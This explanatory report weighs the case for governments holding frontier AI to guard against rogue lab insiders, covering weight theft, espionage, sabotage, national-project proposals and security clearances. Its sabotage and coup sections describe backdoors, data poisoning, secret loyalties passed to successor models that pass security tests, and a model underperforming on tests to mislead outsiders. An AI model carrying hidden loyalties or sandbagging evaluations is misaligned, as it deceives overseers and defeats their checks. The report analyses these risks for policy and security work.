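# State custody of frontier AI as a safeguard against rogue lab insiders

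## What a rogue insider at an AI laboratory could do, and what state custody means

State custody of frontier AI is a proposal that a government should hold the most capable AI systems, or command the people who hold them, whether or not it owns the company. A handful of private companies now build and hold these systems, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters give several reasons for state custody. One is rivalry with China. Another is the claim that a state can guard against a spy, a saboteur or a power-seeking executive on a laboratory's payroll, while a private laboratory cannot.

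An insider here is anyone with authorised access to a laboratory's models, code, data or decisions, from a junior engineer to the chief executive. A rogue insider uses that access to steal, sabotage or seize power, against the interests of the organisation or the public. How much harm they could do depends first on what there is to access.

### What a laboratory holds

The most valuable thing an insider could steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on protecting weights and reported that they attract thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model costs a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments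 that a model reads and writes). A thief therefore avoids almost the whole expense and has a copy that nobody monitors.

Model weights run to terabytes, so a security team has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out of the lab. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind a model, are too small to detect this way. RAND pointed out that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head, and that many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights.

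*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies run their best systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them. GPT-4 was used internally for about six months before its release. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, inside the company in late February 2026, and outsiders learned of it in April. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

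The last asset is computing power. Model weights are useless without chips to run them on. A laboratory has enough chips to run a great many copies of a model at once, and its senior staff decide who gets to use those chips.

People who are not employees can also get access to all this, including some whom few would think of as insiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for querying models directly, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights.

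RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests letting researchers use the model through a restricted interface that answers their queries but never gives them the weights, which eases the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

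RAND also supplied the scale that most later writing on the subject uses. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacker whom a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
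- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 in mid-2026. SL3 explicitly covers insiders, but protection against an employee with a grudge is not necessarily enough against one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which acknowledges that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for the company's security standard.

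### The thief or spy

An insider who wants to steal weights needs permission to read them, a colleague's credentials, or a flaw in the interface, but one who wants to steal secrets may only need to be in the building. The harm depends on who receives what is stolen. Delaney and colleagues note that once the weights are outside, the developer has lost all control of the model, and the new holder can train away its safety measures or use it to automate AI research or carry out large-scale attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

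The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, but those models, from Meta and Mistral, leaked after the companies had shared copies with outsiders. Either laboratories have been lucky or careful, or some thefts have gone unnoticed. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the great majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

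A case from autumn 2026 illustrates spying by an insider more than theft. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025 hid an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room he had no authority to use. Executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government there. Staff found the device about two days after it was installed, and the FBI arrested him on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The complaint does not state why he wanted the recordings. A court has since ordered him to stay in custody, according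 to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

Both sides of the custody debate can cite this case. OpenAI caught the man itself, and quickly, using cameras and its own models, which helped trace the device. On the other hand, if the allegations are true, he was careless enough to leave a bag unattended with a second recorder inside, next to his wallet and identification. A better-trained spy might have gone on listening. OpenAI also had no power to arrest or prosecute him.

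### The saboteur

A saboteur changes the model without taking it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish crude sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for someone else. The most serious form of subversion is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into the model, to serve one person or group. A less serious form is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until the model meets a trigger. Their example is a coding assistant that writes subtle security flaws only when it recognises American government software.

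Some of this needs no inside access, because models first learn from huge quantities of public text, which anyone can publish. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. An outsider cannot know whether his documents will pass the company's filters, but an insider can read the filters and write documents that get through. He can also reach the later stage of training, in which developers shape the model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

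Whether anyone would notice an attack depends on what it is meant to achieve. Ordinary benchmarks reveal a drop in capability, and testers can find a political slant by asking enough political questions. Tampering directly with the weights makes the model's error rate jump, which engineers can detect by comparing it with saved records. Backdoors are harder to find because the tester has to hit on the trigger. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers told an AI judge exactly how a poisoning attack worked and what behaviour it produced, and the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

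In the best-known real case, an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. The case is modest and poorly documented. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a Chinese news source for it, by way of Reuters. If the story is accurate, a very junior person had enough access to do damage. It is not evidence that anyone has yet planted a secret loyalty in a leading model, which would take far more skill.

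### The leader who turns the system to personal power

The third kind of rogue insider is an executive, who doesn't need to break into anything. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews meant to catch them. Writers on custody worry most that such a person could attempt an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many human supporters.

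Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this might happen. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse orders. Advanced AI could remove the need for those people. The paper identifies three risk factors.

An AI workforce could have **singular loyalties**, meaning that it openly obeys one leader instead of the law or the institution. This can begin without a plot. In one scenario, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management says these would hurt productivity. The resulting system will do unethical things that are lawful, which may well include inserting a secret loyalty into the next model.

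**Secret loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve its institution while secretly working for someone else. In 2025, a chief executive who wanted this would have needed a lot of technical help from his staff, and somebody would probably have noticed. Once AI systems do the research, he could use them instead. They could build a successor with the hidden loyalty, and each successor could build the next, until one passes its security tests and the armed forces deploy it.

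**Exclusive access.** A few people could keep others from using AI that outperforms human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. One or two laboratories might gain a long lead over the rest. The chief executive of such a laboratory could demand unmonitored use of its best model, and could have the model underperform on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

All three factors required AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Singular and secret loyalties also required governments and militaries to deploy AI in important roles, which no laboratory controls. Exclusive access did not require this, because a superhuman AI adviser or hacker would be useful to a plotter in private even if no government had deployed one.

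AI has advanced a long way since then, most of all in hacking. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that models of this class may now rival some of the best-resourced human attackers. For several weeks, one company had this capability almost to itself. Many employees shared it, rather than one person holding it alone, but exclusive access would arise in this same interval between building a model and announcing it. AI also now writes much of the code at the leading companies, though human researchers can still see what it is asked to do. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and independence to act on secret loyalties by scheming for a hidden master, but expected that this could change in the near future. No state has replaced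 its soldiers with machines. The full coup scenario is still a forecast, though one of the conditions for it is partly in place.

The board, outside auditors or staff might notice a rogue insider. But auditors may find nothing if their tools are weaker than the laboratory's, and automation would replace the staff. For this reason, Forethought wanted security measures to hold against even the most senior executives. It also listed heads of state and military officials among the likely plotters, which complicates any plan to hand them the technology.

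### What state custody means

People often call state custody nationalisation, which suggests a single dramatic act. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum, and argues that the real questions are who keeps the systems, who controls access to them and who decides on their release. Four arrangements illustrate the range.

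| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | Who holds the weights | Who gives the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government security rules for private firms | The company | The company, to a government standard | Company executives, within the rules |
| Contractor-run work under government command | The company, as contractor | The company or the government, at sites under government control | Officials set the task and can stop it; company managers run the daily work |
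| Merged joint venture | A new body that draws staff from several laboratories | The new body | A board that companies and government share |
| Outright ownership | The state | The state | Officials, up to the head of government |

Security rules are a borderline case. A government that only sets a company's security requirements does not hold the models or command anyone, so on a strict definition this is regulation. It belongs on the scale because the rules can become very demanding and are the main alternative to the other three. Contractor-run work has a long history in the United States, where private organisations manage the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons, and the government owns the sites and sets the mission. A joint venture would go further and merge rival developers into one centralised project, as some proposals for a national AI effort suggest. Its chain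 of command is the hardest to predict because it would depend on the founding agreement.

In mid-2026 the United States was near the bottom of this range. The Cairo Review describes a June executive order that rejected licensing and set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models before release. It also describes a temporary restriction, directed by the government, on access to one of Anthropic's models, so the government was already exercising somewhat more control in practice than the formal rules set out.

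The four arrangements address different rogue insiders. Strict rules on vetting and access address the thief and the saboteur, but they leave the chief executive in charge. Someone outside the company gives the chief executive orders only under the second, third and fourth arrangements. Under all four, mostly the same engineers would probably keep doing the work, because few others can.

### The argument for custody

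Put in order, the case runs as follows:

1. A rogue insider at a frontier laboratory could do grave harm, to the nation and not just to the company.
2. Private laboratories cannot contain that threat with the means they have.
3. Only the state has the means: it can vet staff thoroughly, imprison those who betray their trust, run counterintelligence against foreign spies, and claim democratic authority over a decisive technology.
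4. Therefore the state should hold the technology.

The first premise is strong for theft, because insiders already have something valuable to steal and the opportunity to steal it, but more conditional for coups. Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders supports the second premise, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warns that private companies may lack the resources or information to protect their weights alone. *AI Security Priorities* also calls most technology companies' background checks insufficient.

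Yet that same agenda recommends extending security clearances, or something like them, to the companies' own staff, which is a milder measure than custody. If the state can lend its means to a private laboratory, the first three premises could all be true and the fourth would still not follow. To establish the fourth, a supporter of custody has to show that those means work only when the state is in command, and that the people who take command are less likely to go rogue than the ones they replace.

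## Proposals for a national AI project

The best-known proposals for a national AI project appeared between June 2024 and April 2025. They focused mainly on China and tended to treat insiders as one of several ways China might obtain American AI. This differs from the argument for custody as a safeguard against insiders, because a national project might be the best way to stay ahead of China even if the state controlled its own people no better than a company does. It might also keep spies out but be a poor way to compete.

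### Aschenbrenner's forecast

While a researcher at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). His employer thus treated him as a case of the insider problem he had warned about. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that includes *IV. The Project*, which predicts that the United States government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2025) likened his ambition to that of George Kennan, the diplomat whose "Long Telegram" of 1946 sought to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, so he has a financial as well as a reputational stake in how AI develops.

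Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories, the big cloud-computing companies and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, which would be smoother than seizure. The laboratories would "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) agree to merge into it, a step he compares with the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, the American term for a facility where people can handle intelligence secrets without being overheard. The government would be in charge, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies would go back to selling civilian products, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used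 the technology in the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner compares the relationship to the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The comparison fits badly with the rest of his design. Boeing and Lockheed are rivals with their own chief executives, and the armed forces take command of an aircraft when the company delivers it. A merged venture would have no domestic rival, and the people who built a superintelligent system could use it before delivering it. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point in a footnote. American companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, so his project would be far more private than any earlier programme for a weapon of mass destruction. How well it protected the public against a rogue executive would depend on details he does not specify.

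Insiders matter to his arguments about both security and command. On security, he thinks China can currently steal both the weights and the methods behind them, and that this alone is nearly enough to justify a government project. Preventing this theft would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centres. On command, he argues that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the employees' help. Forethought analysed this danger in detail ten months later.

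Aschenbrenner mentions ordinary employees only in one parenthesis, where he writes that laboratory staff, with "zero vetting", could go rogue unnoticed because the companies have no internal controls. He cites no case. His claim is too strong as a description of the companies in 2026. Their background checks may be insufficient, but they exist, and OpenAI's staff did find the hidden recorder, although that is little evidence of whether other devices went unnoticed.

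Aschenbrenner rejects regulation, the main alternative to custody, because he thinks it would be too slow. If AI systems start improving AI within months, he expects officials to face a new crisis every week, with poor data and no time to push a safety standard through a bureaucracy. Someone will have to decide whether to delay a training run for three months while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the last model. This is an argument for having a commander, but it has little to do with disloyal staff, and it weakens if progress turns out to be slower. Aschenbrenner also admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent.

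His main claim is that some version of the project is coming, whether or not anyone likes it. He calls this claim descriptive rather than normative, which means it can be checked against events.

| When | What Aschenbrenner expected | How things stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI outdoes people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | Broadly true |
| 2026–27 | Fear spreads in Washington, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI | An official commission asked for one in November 2024, but the executive branch chose voluntary cooperation in June 2026 |
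| Late 2026–28 | Laboratories merge, and the core team moves to a secure site | No merger; the laboratories still compete |
| 2027–28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering widely | Well under way: AI writes much of the code at the leading companies |
| 2028–30 | AI research speeds up sharply and produces superintelligence | Too early to judge |

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up better than his political ones. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to bring in the national security agencies. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came close to that example, but the US government went no further than voluntary cooperation and one temporary restriction. A limited version of the Boeing relationship does exist. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but those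 contracts buy AI tools and do not put officials in charge of the developers. His forecast runs to 2028, so it has not failed, but the first serious alarm did not lead to the quick government takeover he expected.

### The commission's recommendation

The comparison with the atomic bomb became an official recommendation five months after Aschenbrenner's essays. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a twelve-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. It can recommend laws but cannot make them. All twelve members approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. The first asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It names two measures in particular:

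- Congress should give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and others, at a pace and scale that fit the goal of American leadership in AGI.
- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project receives national priority.

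A DX rating is the higher of two priority grades that the American government can attach to its orders. When orders conflict, a supplier has to fill rated orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before lower-rated ones. A company that makes AI chips might therefore have to serve the project before its commercial customers. The rating does not affect who works at a laboratory or what they can access.

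The commission's goal is less clear than its measures. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" human capabilities in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. This ambiguity would be a problem in any law, especially one that directed an agency to race to build AGI.

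The recommendation does not make the government the owner of any model, and it does not say who would staff or command the programme. When Axios (2025) asked about this, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, replied that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. That is true, but a space agency was in charge of the first and an army general of the second. A contract can put a company's staff under government orders or just buy what they produce, and the commission did not choose between the two. As written, its proposal is not state custody, though an administration could have built custody on it.

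The recommendation does not mention insiders. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same USCC report, comes closest. It proposes banning China-based investors in strategic technology companies from having board seats and information rights, partly to reduce corporate espionage. Board members are insiders too, and the proposed ban is an ordinary legal prohibition that leaves the company in private hands.

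The same chapter does not make the case for an AGI programme, though a reader would expect to find it there. It compares the United States and China on chips, computing power, models and data, and puts the United States ahead on most of them. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders whom *The New York Times* interviewed in February 2024 put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said two years. However, some analysts thought that by June the best Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 on certain measures. The USCC describes extensive Chinese state support for AI, but no crash programme to build AGI. It lists the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's handicaps, even though the report's first recommendation is a state-directed programme.

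A supporter could answer that a country should protect its lead while it still has one. Kuiken reasoned this way, telling Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China would surprise them, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models impressed American experts in January 2025, seemed to support his view. But this is an argument for urgency, and it supports subsidies or export controls as much as a national project. In the same interview, for instance, the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, said he thought the DeepSeek news would help an administration that was looking at tighter export controls.

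The Special Competitive Studies Project also backed the idea. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (January 2025), urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, with teams to plan short- and long-term technology strategy. It too described a competition with China that America had to win. Two months later the think tank's chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. It argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI. They expected rivals to try to sabotage any bid for lasting American dominance, and thought it reckless to assume that rivals would accept one. If they are right, centralisation might lead foreign intelligence services to try harder to recruit rogue insiders, because they would have a single project to penetrate and a stronger reason to do it.

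Other critics complained that the commission had called for a militarised race on very little evidence, and that racing was about the worst way to build something its makers might not be able to control. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Most Americans would probably agree with him, but his answer concerns which government should hold the system, and the critics doubted that either could control it.

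In February 2025 the commissioners were still taking their report round Congress, which was busy with the budget. Congress has not created the programme, but in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The commission itself turned to other subjects. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has chapters on manufacturing, space and electricity but none on AI. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper on China's open AI models, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mostly about factories. It warns that China could gain an advantage from the industrial data it collects by using AI, even if American controls on training chips succeed. A race to build the most capable model would do little to counter that advantage.

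The White House has used the Manhattan Project more as a comparison than as a plan. President Trump invoked it, along with Apollo, in a March 2025 letter to his science adviser. *A New Golden Age* (2026), a White House report on scientific research in general, reprints the letter. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to apply AI to science using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. His order compared the mission's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. Genesis gives the government its own AI systems to run but does not give it custody of anyone else's.

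### Gladstone AI's plan for a secure project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, give insiders much more weight than the commission did. GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm that writes reports on AI safety and briefs officials. The State Department commissioned an earlier report from the firm in 2022, and Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people for it. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, the Harrises spent twelve months studying how a national project might work or fail.

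Harris and Harris interviewed over 100 specialists, among them laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers and people who build data centres. They toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to assess the security, and asked dozens of congressional offices what was politically possible. This is a good way to find weak points, but it gives little indication of how common they are, especially when so many of the people quoted are anonymous and were chosen by the authors. Harris and Harris also blacked out parts of the text and randomised the length of each gap so that readers couldn't guess the missing words. Readers therefore can't check the hidden details, which include the name of a laboratory that a former defence official thought might be badly compromised and the specifics of a "denial capability", an AI-powered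 tool that seems to be meant for holding back rival projects.

Their central claim is that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. They point out that a large share of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese state is known to use people with family or money in China as sources, including American citizens. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said a running joke was that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

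This is hard to reconcile with the lack of any publicly confirmed theft in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, unless the victims kept quiet. Some infiltration is very likely, given how much China would gain from it. But a joke and a count of passports are weak grounds for near-certainty that every laboratory has been infiltrated. Relatives in China give the Chinese state a way to put pressure on a researcher, but they do not show that it has done so or that the researcher gave in.

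Harris and Harris are more persuasive about what an infiltrated laboratory could lead to. They describe a sequence that several of their national security interviewees considered a real possibility:

1. An American laboratory gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work.
3. China sabotages the laboratory's further progress, in a way that it can deny.
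4. Chinese companies finish the job with the stolen technology.

An insider would be useful at each of the first three steps, as lookout, thief and saboteur. On this view, an American company that races ahead without securing its staff and systems mostly helps its competitor. The paper adds that American agencies are barred from spying on American companies, so China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does.

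The case for custody depends partly on why the companies have not fixed their security. Harris and Harris blame culture and economics. Start-ups that value speed do not easily adopt the habits of an intelligence agency, and they have not accounted for how good state spies are. A former OpenAI researcher, who made clear that he was guessing, told them that the company's leaders understand the danger but expect at most a light penalty for bad security, whereas falling behind would mean losing the race. If he is right, heavy fines and compulsory security standards could make the leaders act without the government taking custody. The case for custody is stronger if a company could not keep Chinese intelligence out however hard it tried.

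Harris and Harris propose a national project that would begin with a new data centre. Security would be designed in from the start, because many components of existing data centres come from China and could contain means of surveillance or sabotage. Moving those supply chains to America would take years. From its first day, the project would be tied to counterintelligence operations, including offensive ones that disrupt rival projects, and it would use each new AI capability to gain more time. A chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons would keep any single person or group from using the system unchecked. Later, an economic "offramp" would bring the benefits to ordinary Americans. Harris and Harris think the right ownership arrangement is not obvious, and raise both outright nationalisation and contracts to support government research as possibilities. They also recommend steps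 that the government could take at once, without a national project.

They wanted construction to start within months, since many people in the industry thought that AI would automate most software engineering in under a year. Insiders told them in February 2025 that AI was already writing as much as half of one laboratory's code. The expectation was only a little early. If Chinese intelligence really has sources in every leading laboratory, a national project that hires its researchers from those laboratories will hire some of the sources too. The new building would keep out bugged components, but the government would still have to identify any compromised researchers among the hundreds it needed.

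*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (July 2025) analyses a scenario in which the American government has taken direct control of AGI development, and sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. The list is as useful to opponents of centralisation as to supporters, since it treats a government project as needing safeguards of its own.

### Public ownership for other reasons

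Some advocates of public ownership worry about corporate control much more than about spies or China. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued for several years for "public AI", meaning models that public institutions build and run, and that are accountable to citizens. They object that a handful of companies now decide, with profit in mind, what the most important AI systems are for and whom they serve. Because they object to decisions the companies have authorised, their argument would apply even if every employee were loyal.

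Public AI of this kind would compete with the private laboratories but leave their insiders in place. It also tends to conflict with state custody in practice. Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, is an example of what supporters have in mind. Its makers published the weights so that anyone could inspect and use them. A government that took over frontier AI to stop thieves from copying it could not publish the weights. People who want public AI for openness and those who want it for secrecy may therefore both call for nationalisation but disagree about nearly everything that follows.

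### The Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Contractors did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed. But the government owned the plants and the bombs, and the contractors answered to Groves.

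Aschenbrenner uses the American atomic bomb project as a precedent mainly because of its slow start. In 1939, Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter about the bomb, drafted by his fellow physicist Leo Szilard. The government formed a committee, but Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and the full effort started only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same pattern, with a long period of government inaction and then a sudden, full-scale effort. One could equally read this history as a warning about putting the government in charge, as he proposes.

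The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails first because AI is already a commercial industry, while no industry was making atomic bombs in 1942. The army could choose the sites, hire people on wartime terms and plan for secrecy from the beginning. A government that centralised AI today would be taking over working businesses, with shareholders, overseas customers and employees who never agreed to live under guard. It would also have trouble keeping the project secret. Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, nor did Vice President Truman, and Aschenbrenner thinks the country should not repeat that secrecy.

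The aims also differ. Groves had to produce a working bomb, which a test could confirm, and he had done so by the summer of 1945. There is no agreement on what would count as finishing AGI, as the commission's definition shows, and developers use each model to help build the next. A government that took emergency powers for the length of such a project might have no clear point at which to give them up.

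The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for guarding against insiders. The army fenced off Los Alamos, censored the mail and investigated the staff. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on secrets. Security officers caught none of the three during the war. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, several months before Fuchs confessed.

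The secrets saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to spend years finding uranium, building reactors and producing their own plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would not have to do any comparable work.

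## Vetting and monitoring staff

The army admitted Klaus Fuchs to Los Alamos on the British government's assurance that he was reliable. Governments vet people much more thoroughly today, and supporters of state custody consider this one of their best arguments. They say only a state can look deeply enough into someone's life to decide whether to trust them with frontier AI.

Governments have investigative powers that companies lack, but American officials already use those powers to vet private employers' staff in several dangerous industries.

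### How a Top Secret clearance works

A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. Top Secret is the highest of the three American levels. A federal agency, or a company that does classified work for one, has to sponsor each applicant for a clearance, so a laboratory without such work can't get its engineers cleared.

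The applicant first fills in a questionnaire. For most people this is still Standard Form 86, which runs to more than 100 pages. It covers ten years of homes, jobs and schools, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime. The government is slowly introducing a simpler form. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, counted only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026.

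Investigators then check the answers. They run the applicant's fingerprints through the FBI's criminal records and collect credit, court, school and employment records. They interview the applicant and talk to colleagues, neighbours and sometimes former spouses. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most of this work. DCSA says it makes 85% of the government's national security clearance decisions (DCSA, 2025).

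Next, an adjudicator reads the file and decides whether to grant clearance. The decision follows the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists what should raise concern and what might reduce it. For example, having a brother in Shanghai raises a concern about foreign influence, which the applicant can reduce by showing that the two rarely speak or that his own ties to the United States are much stronger. The adjudicator weighs everything known about the applicant, good and bad, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

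The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require a polygraph, the "lie detector" that records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Some especially sensitive programmes elsewhere also require one, but an ordinary Top Secret clearance does not. The narrower version of the test covers only espionage, sabotage and secret foreign contacts, while a broader version adds crime, drugs and other private conduct.

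Vetting continues after a person receives a clearance. Until recently, investigators repeated their work only every few years, so new debts or troubling associations could go unnoticed for a long time. The government has replaced nearly all of these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and terrorism records and alert security staff to anything new. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reports that about 984,000 employees of private contractors are in the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's system.

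An alert is only useful if somebody investigates it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. This helped push DCSA's total backlog from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer. Contractors complained to the agency that they could not reliably predict how long an alert would take to resolve, and that some of the people flagged were still working in trusted positions. The council rated the government's progress on managing risk as "poor", largely because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

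### Eight months for a decision

In mid-2026, a contractor's employee waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance Q1 2026 update* (2026) gave 227 days for the last quarter of 2025, but that figure left out the slowest tenth of cases, so the two are not directly comparable.

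Figures for the whole government look better but still miss the targets. Investigations for high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret access, averaged 82 days against a goal of 45. The whole process took 148 days in early 2026, about twice the target, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. In its work on the government's vetting software, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that agencies had missed their goals in nearly every phase of the process and that Top Secret cases had taken increasingly long between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. GAO reported in December 2025 that the timeliness data were too unreliable for proper oversight, so these figures deserve some caution.

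AI may speed up vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official on using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. Individual checks may well have gone from months to hours, but the clearance process as a whole had not yet done so.

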